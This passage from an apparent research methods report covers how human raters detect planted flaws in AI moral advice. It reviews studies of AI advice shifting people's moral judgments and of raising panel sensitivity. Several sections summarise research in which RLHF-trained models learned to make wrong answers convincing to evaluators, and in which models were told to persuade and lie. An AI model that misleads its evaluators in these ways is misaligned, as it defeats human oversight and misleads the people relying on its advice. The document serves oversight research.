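|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers flagged | 20 of 40 (50%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Clean answers flagged | 4 of 40 (10%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Correct judgments | 56 of 80 (70%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.06 |
| c | 0.64 | −0.14 |

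For A, z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.28 and c is 0.64. For B, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(35%) is −0.39, so d′ is 1.06 and c is −0.14.

B catches ten more flaws than A but raises ten more false alarms, so their accuracy is identical. B's d′ is lower, however, so B is worse at telling flawed answers from clean ones. If A lowered her threshold until she flagged 35% of the clean answers, as B does, the model predicts that she would catch about 81% of the flaws, compared with B's 75%.

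That prediction depends on the bell curves. A simpler model assumes that a rater either sees a flaw or guesses. B flags 35% of clean answers by guessing, so he should also flag 35% of the flaws he doesn't see. He would then need to see about 62% of the flaws to reach his hit rate of 75%, while A would need to see only 44% to reach A's own hit rate. Under this model B is better at detecting flaws, and we can't tell from the flags alone which model is right.

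### Making raters name the flaw

Researchers can get more evidence by asking raters to point to the flaw and explain it. Suppose A names the planted flaw in 18 of her 20 hits and B in 19 of his 30. If B had really seen 62% of the flaws, he should have named about 25. His lead over A shrinks from ten flaws to one, which suggests that many of his other hits were lucky.

Two people who don't know which rater wrote an explanation should decide whether it matches the planted flaw. For the answer that omits the 84-year-old woman's wish to stay at home, "it leaves out what she wants" would match, but "it sounds cold" would not. An explanation that names a different problem should be checked again, because the rater may have found a real error that the designers missed.

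Researchers should calculate d′ from all flags, whether or not the person names the right flaw, and report the share of flaws named as a separate measure. Counting only flags that name the right flaw as hits would hold flawed answers to a stricter standard than clean ones. For example, someone who flags half of all answers at random has a d′ of 0. If they name the right flaw in a fifth of their hits, the stricter count would cut their hit rate from 50% to 10% and their d′ to −1.28, a worse-than-chance score for someone who was only guessing.

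### Flags and missing flags when flaws are rare

Half of the answers in this test are flawed, but the share may be much lower in real use. Suppose 5% of a system's answers are flawed and the raters keep the same hit and false-alarm rates. Out of 2,000 answers, 100 would be flawed and 1,900 would be clean.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 50 | 75 |
| False alarms | 190 | 665 |
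| Share of flags that are correct | 21% | 10% |
| Flawed answers left unflagged | 50 of 1,760 (2.8%) | 25 of 1,260 (2.0%) |

If a social worker spends ten minutes checking each flag, using B instead of A takes about 83 more hours and finds 25 more flaws. The extra time might be worth it when a bad recommendation could move someone out of her home, so the rater with the higher d′ isn't always the better choice.

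An answer without a flag may still be flawed. When A doesn't flag an answer, the chance that it has a flaw falls from 5% to 2.8%, which is a useful but modest reduction. The form should also have a "no flaw found" button, so that researchers can distinguish answers that a rater judged to be fine from those she skipped.

Accuracy is especially misleading when flaws are rare. A rater who never flags anything would judge 95% of these answers correctly. Her d′ can't be calculated, because z(0%) is infinite. A common fix is to add half a flag to each count and one answer to each total, so zero flags out of 40 becomes 0.5 out of 41.

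### Confidence ratings

A yes-or-no question hides how close each decision was. If A instead rates each answer on a five-point scale, researchers can see what would happen at several thresholds. Here is one pattern consistent with her earlier results:

| What counts as a flag | Flawed answers flagged | Clean answers flagged | Correct flags if 5% of answers are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Surely flawed" only | 11 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 37% |
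| "Probably flawed" or above | 20 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 21% |
| "Not sure" or above | 28 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 13% |
| "Probably fine" or above | 35 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 8% |

An ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed answer gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. The area is 78% for A, and guessing would give 50%. This measure doesn't require assuming bell curves or choosing a threshold.

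Payment can distort confidence ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) asked people how confident they were that computer programs were correct. A judgment at 75% confidence earned $4 if it was right and $2 if it was wrong, while "unsure" always earned $2. Someone who was unsure therefore could not earn less by claiming 75% confidence. The researchers deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers and warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities.

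### How many answers and raters

Eighty answers are too few to establish that B is worse than A at telling flawed answers from clean ones, though they do show that B flags more freely. The 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from about 0.6 to 1.9 for A and from about 0.5 to 1.6 for B. Each rater would have to judge roughly 1,300 flawed and 1,300 clean answers for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in d′ this small.

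Most researchers want to know how well people in general detect flaws, so they can spread the work over many raters. But the number of different flaws still matters, because some are much easier to spot than others. Suppose raters catch half of all flaws on average, and the catch rate varies between flaws with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Ignoring differences between raters, the margins of error would be:

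| Different flaws | Raters per flaw | Total judgments | 95% margin on the hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | ±13 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | ±12 points |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | ±7 points |

Ten times as many raters barely helps, while four times as many flaws nearly halves the margin at no extra cost in judgments.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used methods that suit this problem. They chose sample sizes of 120 to 400 people by running simulations based on pilot data. Their analysis allowed for the large differences between questions. In a preliminary test of their 30 science, logic and factual questions, the share of people who answered a question correctly ranged from 19% to 88%.

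No rater should see both versions of a case, so a rater who judges 40 flawed and 40 clean answers needs 80 different cases. Testing for a hidden moral priority takes raters longer, because each item is a set of answers. If each set has twelve answers of 90 words, 80 sets would take about six hours just to read.

### How often people miss errors in other subjects

We know of no experiment in which researchers planted subtle moral flaws in AI advice and measured how many readers detected them, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from fields in which researchers know the right answer.

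Wen and colleagues studied how training a model on human ratings affects people's ability to catch the model's errors. Developers train a second model to predict people's ratings, then adjust the original model to earn higher predicted ratings. If raters tend to overlook a certain kind of error, the training doesn't discourage it, and the model may learn to make its errors look convincing.

The researchers tested this with small models that are now obsolete. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. For the programs, training used two simple automatic tests instead of human ratings.

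| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong answer that an evaluator accepts, which is called a miss here. In these terms, the hit rate for programs fell from 70.4% to 52.1%.

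People also approved more answers overall after the training, so they may have become more accepting as well as less discerning. A rough calculation for the general chatbot ratings suggests both. If about half of the answers were correct at each stage, the reported error rates imply that people wrongly rejected about 35% of correct answers before training and 26% afterwards. Their d′ would then have fallen from about 0.5 to 0.1, while c rose from about 0.15 to 0.6. (The published rates come from slightly different sets of questions, so these figures are only approximate.)

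Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the claim about training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers wasn't given the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check whether it was true. They reran one setting with these problems fixed and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

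Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. Their criticism casts doubt on how often ordinary training produces misleading models, but not on the finding that people accepted many wrong answers from the models in that study. The time limit probably contributed, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. But the study's researchers had dropped freelancers who did badly during practice, including some who agreed with the model blindly, so less carefully chosen readers might have missed even more.

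Later studies also suggest that people have trouble with persuasive falsehoods. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated the truth of news headlines before and after an AI assessed them. False explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. According to the study's 2024 preprint, a false label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Explanations that didn't logically support the label were less convincing for false headlines. This suggests some sensitivity to bad logic, but the study didn't ask participants to identify the error. The explanations also came from GPT-3, a long-outdated model.

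People may notice a problem in an argument and still accept its conclusion. In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 602 people and asked ten others to think aloud as they read deceptive arguments. Some readers distrusted particular details but were still persuaded by the overall story. A study that measured only agreement would count these readers as having missed the flaw, which is another reason to ask about flaws directly.

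People may also overlook clues in how a deceptive system writes. In a pilot of a game called *RogueAI* (2026), players picked the deceptive one of two AI agents 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple statistical model that used question marks, hedging words, ellipses and length picked correctly 75.6% of the time. The researchers fitted that model to data from the same game, so the clues might not work elsewhere.

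Jones and colleagues provide the most recent and detailed evidence. In one experiment, GPT-4.5 discussed four questions with each person. The researchers then chose another question that the person had answered correctly with great confidence (95% on average) and had the AI argue for the wrong answer. When people got no feedback on the first four questions, the AI persuaded 48% of them if it had been wrong every time and 38% if it had been right every time, a difference that could easily be chance. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, it persuaded 21% if it had been wrong every time and 67% if it had been right. People could learn to distrust an AI that had been wrong, but only when they were told the correct answers.

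In a later experiment with GPT-5, people were always told the correct answers. In the final conversation, the AI persuaded people 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. If each refusal to be persuaded counts as a flag, the hit rate is 37%, the false-alarm rate is 22% and d′ is 0.44. The same calculation for human advisers gives a d′ of 0.83, although the difference between AI and human advisers was not statistically significant.

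### How far the evidence carries over to morality

These studies show that intelligent, motivated people can miss a large share of errors when the argument for a wrong answer is persuasive. The evidence applies best to false premises and to verdicts that don't follow from their reasons, because these kinds of error are the same in any subject. It is less relevant to missing stakeholders, since an answer can leave someone out without stating anything false. It has almost no bearing on hidden moral priorities, because the errors in these studies were in individual answers rather than in a pattern across many.

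The miss rates that Jones and colleagues found don't apply to an ordinary AI adviser. They told their AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, so an ordinary adviser's mistakes might be easier to catch. But their participants could learn the right answer afterwards, while the son in the care case may never find out whether the advice was sound.

Readers of moral advice may also be swayed by the recommendation without examining the argument. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five influenced people's judgments even when the advice included no reason. If people respond the same way to longer answers that do give reasons, they could easily miss a flaw in those reasons.

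Strong moral opinions could have the opposite effect. Jones and colleagues found that people were harder to persuade when they were more confident in their initial answer. Someone who firmly believes that the woman should stay at home may resist bad advice to move her, but may also flag a clean answer just because it recommends residential care. Researchers can check for this by asking for each rater's own verdict before showing the answer, then comparing false-alarm rates for clean answers that agree and disagree with that verdict.

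## How AI moral advice changes the people who evaluate it

A rater who reads moral advice may come to agree with it, and she then judges it by a standard it helped set. She may be a better judge than before if its reasons convinced her, but if she accepted the recommendation only because the adviser made it, which philosophers call deference, she is no longer an independent check on the adviser. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much AI advice changes people's moral judgments, and a few have tried to find out whether reasons or deference caused the change.

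### Contradictory advice about a runaway trolley

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked several times in slightly different words. Some answers were for the sacrifice and others against it. They kept three answers on each side and showed each US participant one of them before a trolley dilemma. Participants had to decide either whether to divert the trolley towards one person (the "switch" version) or whether to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it (the "bridge" version).

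In both dilemmas, participants' judgments followed the answer they had read. In the bridge dilemma, where most people normally refuse to push someone, the advice was enough to reverse the majority view. Attributing the answer to ChatGPT rather than to a human moral adviser made little difference, though in the bridge dilemma the difference was close to statistical significance (p = 0.054).

Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the researchers had assigned the advice at random, so if participants could discount it, the judgments they said they would have made without it shouldn't have depended on which advice they got. Instead, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have approved of it anyway. Fewer participants (67%) thought that the others would have judged the same without advice. Evaluators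 therefore can't find out whether advice has influenced their raters by asking them.

The study has two weaknesses. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but, as planned, analysed only the 767 who could afterwards identify both their adviser and its recommendation. These people had probably read most carefully, so the average effect across all 1,851 may have been smaller. The study also had no group without advice, so it is unclear whether both kinds of answer moved people or only one did.

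*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added a group that got no advice. Of the 111 Japanese adults in this group, 50.5% approved of pulling the switch and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. A few weeks later, another 1,814 people each read GPT-4's advice on one of four decisions, labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from an expert. Under either label, the advice moved people's judgments about the switch in the recommended direction, but it had no detectable effect on their judgments about pushing the stranger.

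Ikeda suggests that logical advice has little power over decisions driven by negative emotion, such as horror at pushing someone to his death. But the study may have been too small to detect an effect. With about 113 people per condition, it could reliably detect only shifts of roughly 17 percentage points or more in the bridge dilemma. Ikeda also kept everyone in the analysis, including anyone who had barely read the advice, whereas Krügel and colleagues removed such people.

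The other two decisions were not moral dilemmas, and the results were also mixed. Advice from ChatGPT persuaded people to wait a year for a larger payment but not to take a smaller one immediately. Advice to choose a male surgeon with 20 years of experience over a woman with 30 made more people choose him. Advice to choose the woman had little effect, but 78% of the people who got no advice chose her.

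People who worried more about making wrong decisions were more likely to be swayed, while trust in AI made no detectable difference. However, Ikeda identified the swayed participants by asking what they would have chosen without the advice, a question that people in the earlier experiment could not answer reliably.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

These experiments used trolley dilemmas, which are rare in life, and didn't show why people changed their minds. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) addressed both problems in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, with three studies of everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

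In Study 1, 189 UK adults read GPT-4o's advice on six dilemmas and marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. Each participant got either only selfish or only altruistic advice, and was told it came from either ChatGPT or a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who got selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than people who got altruistic advice. The stated source made no significant difference, even though participants considered the philosopher more reliable.

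The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the label doesn't matter, because each combination of label and advice had fewer than 50 people. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −13 to +9 points for how much the label changed the effect of the advice. The study might therefore have missed a label effect nearly as large as the effect of the advice.

Study 2 gives stronger evidence that people don't take an adviser's record into account. Each of 490 people first judged a dilemma, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI two questions of their own. For half of them, it gave sensible answers. For the rest, the researchers had instructed it to give useless ones. For example, it advised someone with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the sensible version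 38 and the useless one −33. After one more piece of advice of the same quality, everyone saw a sensible-looking recommendation on the original dilemma and judged the dilemma again.

The chatbot's record of useless advice didn't protect people from its influence. Judgments after selfish and altruistic advice differed by about 24 points among people who had used the sensible chatbot and by about 29 points among those who had used the useless one. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance, but the data make it unlikely that the bad record reduced the effect by more than about 5 points. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the people who learned to distrust an AI had been told the correct answers, which people facing a moral dilemma don't have. Warning raters that a system is unreliable may therefore do little to make them resist its next plausible answer.

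Study 3 tested the effect of the reasons themselves. Another 663 people judged a dilemma, used the sensible chatbot and then got a selfish recommendation. One group read it with the same ordinary reasons as before. Another read it followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma, which matched the length but added no reasons. The third group read it with absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

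Ordinary reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons. A bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. The researchers hadn't predicted this backfire when they registered the study, and they advise caution about it. No group judged the dilemma twice without advice, so it is also unclear how much of the movement was a reaction to the advice.

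Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to AI advice one answer at a time. In their account, people check whether the advice seems good enough and, unless something looks obviously wrong, move towards the recommendation because the AI made it. But participants tended to deny that the recommendation alone was a reason to change their answers.

The evidence for this reading is good but not conclusive. The reported averages imply that advice with ordinary reasons moved people by about 10 points and advice without reasons moved them by about 7. A rough 95% interval for the difference is −1 to 7 points, so the reasons could have added nothing or doubled the effect. The reasons were also fairly obvious, such as $300 being more than $200 in the laptop case, so a recommendation alone may have prompted people to reconsider a reason they already had. That would not be pure deference, although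 the AI's endorsement would still have prompted the rethinking.

### What this implies about subtle flaws

The result with absurd reasons suggests that most readers would react badly to the version of the care advice that praises the residential home's lucky street number. It doesn't show that they would notice if the advice left out the 84-year-old woman's wish to stay in her own house, because the advice would still look sensible. If people accept whatever seems good enough, they would probably accept it.

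One of the supposedly good justifications contains a flaw of this kind. The advice to sell the laptop online omits the fact that the seller has already made a promise, and it includes the assurance that his uncle "will likely understand". A careful reader could object to both, even if she thought selling for $300 was acceptable. The researchers chose this dilemma for Study 2 partly because its advice had worked well in Study 1.

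This still doesn't test flaw detection, because participants knew about the promise from the dilemma and nobody asked them whether the advice had left anything out. Some may have noticed the omission and moved towards the selfish option anyway, because they valued the money more after thinking about it. Researchers should also avoid testing raters only with absurd flaws, since a panel could catch all of them and still miss most of a competent model's errors.

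### Whether people defer more to AI than to people

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl reached a similar conclusion in *Justification optional* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people. Participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them. The experiment used a single sacrificial dilemma and a short justification. Landes and colleagues improved on this design by matching the length of the advice and letting people use the chatbot first. The 2025 preprint *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* appears to be an earlier version of *Justification optional*, so the two shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

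Reasons made no more difference when the advice supposedly came from a human moral adviser. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral thesis with four experiments, also found that advice from AI and from people had comparable effects. In the last experiment, participants made a decision, received advice and decided again. They changed their minds more often when the advice opposed their first choice, and how helpful they found the advice predicted whether they would change. In another experiment, participants who got conflicting advice from an AI and a human based their choice on the advice's content and helpfulness, not on who gave it.

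People probably defer to AI advice much as they defer to human advice. This deference can still harm an evaluation, because one model can give the same slanted recommendation to everyone on a rating panel, while a human adviser can influence only the people she talks to.

### Changes that last for weeks

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, an April 2026 preprint by Teng, Zhong and colleagues, describes an experiment with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Each person rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler, on a scale from 1 to 9. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. In four of the conversations the chatbot secretly tried to change the rating, and in the other four it discussed neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

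When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later, when 47 people responded. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 at two weeks, among only 26 people. Ratings of the acts paired with neutral chats did not change significantly on average.

The way the researchers chose the direction of persuasion is a problem. The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. But unusually high or low ratings are partly due to chance, so the next rating tends to fall after a high one and rise after a low one. This regression to the mean produces the same pattern as successful persuasion. The average change in the neutral conversations can hide it, because falls from high ratings cancel out rises from low ones.

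The researchers checked for this by splitting the neutral conversations by whether the first rating was high or low. Right after the chats, only the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change moved significantly, which is good evidence of an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, ratings of the high-rated neutral acts also fell significantly, while ratings of the acts the chatbot had argued about stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as proof that the persuasion lasted. But it also means that the gap between the two groups was narrowing, and the researchers don't report how the groups' changes from first to last rating compare, which would show whether the effect lasted.

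They also say participants were unaware of the manipulation, because participants rated both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But someone can know that a chatbot is trying to persuade her and still find it pleasant, so asking participants directly whether they had noticed would have given better evidence. The chats about pets also don't show how much people would have changed their ratings if they had simply thought about the act for five minutes.

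In another preprint, *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a better design for measuring lasting effects. They instructed GPT-4o to reason either from moral rules (deontology) or from overall consequences (utilitarianism). In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with one of the two versions, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

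In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, and in the other half it doesn't. This lets the researchers estimate a person's utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately. Suppose she rejects 50% of the harmful acts that do more good than harm and 90% of those that don't. Her utilitarian score is the difference, 0.4, which measures how much the consequences changed her answers. Her deontological score is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83, which estimates how often she rejects harm when consequences don't determine her answer.

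People moved towards the principle built into their model. Straight after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological score and 0.98 in utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Because the researchers assigned the models at random, the remaining gaps are fairly strong evidence of a lasting effect. According to the abstract, the effects had "only slight decay", but the deontological gap had shrunk by about 40%. About a fifth of the recruits had dropped out, and participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier verdicts.

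A second study with 274 people included a group that worked without a model, and again found shifts in line with each model's principle. Participants then rated 11 policies that the models had not discussed, including mandatory vaccination and compulsory organ donation. The rule-based model appeared to reduce support for these policies by strengthening people's deontological inclinations, while the consequence-based model had no such indirect effect. The link between inclinations and policy views is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the models at random but couldn't assign the inclinations. If the link is causal, discussing one set of cases with an AI may change how a rater later judges quite different cases.

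The highest reported rates of changed minds come from Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*. They asked 56 younger and 74 older Japanese adults to judge the switch and bridge versions of the trolley dilemma, then played each person a recording of ChatGPT generating a counterargument to their answer. Afterwards, 32% reversed their judgment on the switch version and 37% on the bridge version. People who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it, but trust in AI again did not predict reversal.

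These percentages don't measure how persuasive the AI was. Everyone got a counterargument, so we can't know how many would have switched after a human's argument or after just being asked again. A one-step move on the six-point scale, from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate", counted as a reversal. An experimenter also reminded participants of their first answer before playing the recording, which may have made some of them think their answer was wrong.

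| Study | People analysed | Judged before advice | Comparison without moral advice | Human or human-labelled adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues | 767 | No | No | Yes |
| Ikeda | 1,814 | No | Separate sample of 111 | Yes |
| Landes and colleagues, Study 1 | 189 | No | No | Yes |
| Landes and colleagues, Study 2 | 490 | Yes | No | No |
| Landes and colleagues, Study 3 | 663 | Yes | No | No |
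| Teng and colleagues | 53 | Yes | Neutral chats, same people | No |
| Lyu and colleagues, Study 1 | 124 | Yes | No | No |
| Lyu and colleagues, Study 2 | 274 | No | Yes | No |
| Tamura and colleagues | 130 | Yes | No | No |

None of the studies in the table has all three controls. They all found that advice changes stated judgments, but their estimates of how much are unreliable. Stated judgments may also be easier to change than behaviour. In the study of multi-turn conversations mentioned earlier, neither AI nor human advice changed people's choices when real rewards were at stake.

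### Telling learning from deference

Changing one's mind after hearing advice can be good. Landes and colleagues point out that reading ethics books or asking friends about a difficult situation would otherwise have little point. Suppose a rater thinks the 84-year-old woman should move, then reads an answer that raises the question of why she fell. The rater realises that a loose rug could explain both falls and decides that the family should check the house first. The rater has learned something, and it would be odd to treat her new view as contamination.

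Measuring how far she moved won't distinguish this from deference. A study could separate the two by giving some people only the recommendation, others only the reasons, and a third group both. Here are invented shifts towards the recommended option, in points out of 100:

| What people read | If they mostly defer | If they mostly learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 7 | 1 |
| Reasons only | 1 | 7 |
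| Both | 8 | 8 |

A study with only complete answers would find 8 points in either case. The comparison isn't perfect, since readers can often guess the recommendation from the reasons, and a recommendation without reasons can prompt people to think of their own.

New cases provide a further check. After reading advice that mentions the cause of the falls, raters could judge one woman who tripped on a rug and another whose falls come from an untreatable heart condition. Raters who understood the reason should treat the two women differently, while those who only absorbed "frail people should move" will probably recommend residential care for both.

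Researchers could also compare a sound argument with one that has a hidden gap before the verdict. If people are learning from the reasons, the sound argument should change their views more. If both arguments change their views equally, people either are deferring to the AI or can't see the gap, and asking them to identify the flaw would help show which.

Learning still complicates an evaluation. A rater who learns from the first ten answers to ask about causes will catch more omissions in the next seventy than an ordinary reader would. The rater's score then overstates how well the woman's son is likely to catch omissions in a single answer.

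### Recording a judgment before the advice

The simplest protection is to have raters judge each case before they read the answer. In the care case, a rater would read only the son's message, mark her view on a scale from 0 (stay at home) to 100 (residential care), and say how confident she is. She would then read the adviser's answer, flag any flaw and mark her view again. Her first rating gives the researchers a baseline that doesn't rely on her memory or introspection.

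They could also ask her to list the important considerations beforehand. If she lists the mother's wish and then fails to flag an answer that leaves it out, she probably knew it mattered. But making the list may help her notice the omission, and stating a view in advance may make her defend it. A second group should therefore read the answers without judging the cases first. Comparing the groups' hit rates and false-alarm rates would show how much the procedure changes what people flag.

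Researchers should record the direction of each change as well as its size. Landes and colleagues report an average change of 18.5 points in Study 2, but that figure counts changes in either direction, including changes unrelated to the advice. A group that judges the cases twice with no advice in between would show how much people's answers vary without it.

Researchers should also randomly assign which option the advice recommends. Suppose raters move 10 points towards residential care after answers that recommend it, and 4 points towards home after answers that recommend staying there. If both kinds of answer are equally persuasive, the advice accounts for 7 points (half of 10 + 4), and a general drift towards residential care accounts for the other 3 (half of 10 − 4). Had the researchers tested only answers recommending residential care, they would have attributed all 10 points to the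 advice. Equal persuasiveness is a questionable assumption, though, since selfish advice moved people further than altruistic advice in Study 2.

### Checking whether raters' standards drift

Raters' standards may drift over a long evaluation, though none of these experiments followed raters through one. Someone who has read 40 answers, 38 of which recommend residential care, may come to see it as the normal choice and stop asking whether the answer has justified it. Each rater should see the cases in a random order, because otherwise a change in the rater's standards will look like a difference between early and late cases. Random order spreads the effect of drift across the cases but doesn't prevent it.

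Limiting how many answers each rater reads from one system should help, but nobody knows where the limit should be. A limit also conflicts with the search for hidden moral priorities, which requires raters to read many answers together. Showing raters only the verdicts, without the justifications, may not protect them, because a bare recommendation was about as persuasive as one with reasons. It is probably safer to have raters record their own verdicts on the whole set before they see the adviser's.

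Re-testing raters on fixed items can show whether the limit is too high. Designers could prepare two sets of answers matched for difficulty, each with ten flawed and ten clean answers, and give raters one set at the start and the other at the end. Half of the raters should get the sets in reverse order so that any remaining difference in difficulty cancels out. At 90 words per answer, both sets together take about 15 minutes to read.

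Suppose raters flag 50% of flawed answers and 10% of clean ones at the start, but only 35% and 5% at the end. Their ability to tell the answers apart has barely changed (d′ goes from 1.28 to 1.26), but they have become more reluctant to flag anything. New instructions or fresh raters might correct that. One rater's result on ten flawed answers is too noisy, so researchers would have to pool results across raters. Even with 50 raters, the margin of error on the change in the share of flawed answers flagged is about 6 points if the judgments are independent.

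Researchers should also explain the study to raters afterwards. Tamura and colleagues told participants that the dilemmas had no correct answers and that they had prepared a counterargument to either judgment, so the AI's disagreement was not an assessment of anyone's answer. In a test with planted flaws, researchers should also show raters which answers contained them and how much the raters' own judgments changed, since most people seem to underestimate the change. If there is a follow-up two weeks later, the full explanation has to wait until then, and the consent form should say so. Raters who have heard the explanation know what to look for, so they can't stand in for ordinary readers in the next test.

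## Choosing a panel of raters and combining their judgments

A single reader can easily miss half the flaws in a set of answers, so researchers usually have several people judge each answer. A panel can catch far more flaws than one person if its members notice different ones and the researchers don't discard those that only a few members noticed.

### Whom to recruit

A panel for the council's care adviser should include people affected by its advice, such as older people who live alone, residents of care homes, and the sons and daughters who would have to help. A daughter who has spent a winter living with her mother to care for her will probably notice when an answer assumes, without asking, that someone else will do the same. The panel also needs people who know care settings, such as home carers and social workers. They would reject the claim that people in residential care don't fall,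 while other raters might accept it.

Raters' moral and political views matter too, such as those on what adult children owe their parents or how much the state should pay for someone to stay at home. A rater who already thinks safety comes first may not notice that an answer leaves out what the woman wants.

Researchers often recruit by age, sex and ethnicity instead, because these are easy to record. How much this helps depends on the task. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variance in the ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained 27%. The requests were chosen to range from harmless to plainly dangerous, so their features were bound to explain more of the variance, but 2% is still small.

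*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares five datasets. Raters' demographics, especially age, were strongly connected with their ratings of how doctors talk to patients, but had little connection with safety ratings of chatbot conversations. The care case is more like a conversation with a doctor, so a panel of students would be a poor choice. The safest approach is to ask people directly about their relevant experience and views ("Have you ever arranged care for a parent?") and to use demographic quotas as a supplement.

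### Counting flags from nine raters

Suppose nine people judge each answer independently, and each person flags 30% of flawed answers (the hit rate) and 10% of clean ones (the false-alarm rate). The chance that exactly k of them flag a flawed answer is C(9, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(9 − k), where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k people from nine. For any rule based on the number of flags, the panel's hit rate is the sum of these chances over every k for which the rule counts the answer as flawed. The same sum with 0.1 in place of 0.3 and 0.9 in place of 0.7 gives the panel's false-alarm rate.

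| Flags | Flawed answers with at least this many | Clean answers with at least this many | Chance that an answer with exactly this many is flawed, if 5% of all answers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 61% | 2% |
| 2 | 80% | 23% | 8% |
| 3 | 54% | 5% | 24% |
| 4 | 27% | 0.8% | 55% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.1% | 82% |

A majority rule, which requires five flags, catches 10% of the flaws, fewer than one rater catches alone. Larger panels do even worse, and a majority rule with 25 raters catches under 2%. Condorcet's theorem, which *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves, doesn't apply here because it requires voters who are right more than half the time, and these raters correctly flag only 30% of flawed answers.

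Treating an answer as flawed when at least three raters flag it catches 54% of flawed answers and misclassifies 5% of clean ones. Flawed answers get 2.7 flags on average, compared with 0.9 for clean ones, so they reach three flags much more often. With 25 raters, a threshold of six flags catches 81% of flawed answers and misclassifies 3% of clean ones.

The last column shows that a majority vote can mislead. When four of nine raters flag an answer, it is more likely than not to be flawed, even though the majority thinks it is fine.

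Designers have to choose the threshold on one set of planted flaws and test it on another. A threshold chosen because it did best on one set will look better on that set than on others.

### Flaws that nobody on the panel sees

These figures depend on the raters being independent. Suppose instead that half of the flaws are invisible to everyone on the panel, and that each rater catches each remaining flaw with probability 0.6. The average hit rate is still 0.3, so each rater's score looks the same.

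| Panel and rule | Flaws caught if raters are independent | Flaws caught if half are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 9 raters, 5 flags | 10% | 37% |
| 9 raters, 3 flags | 54% | 49% |
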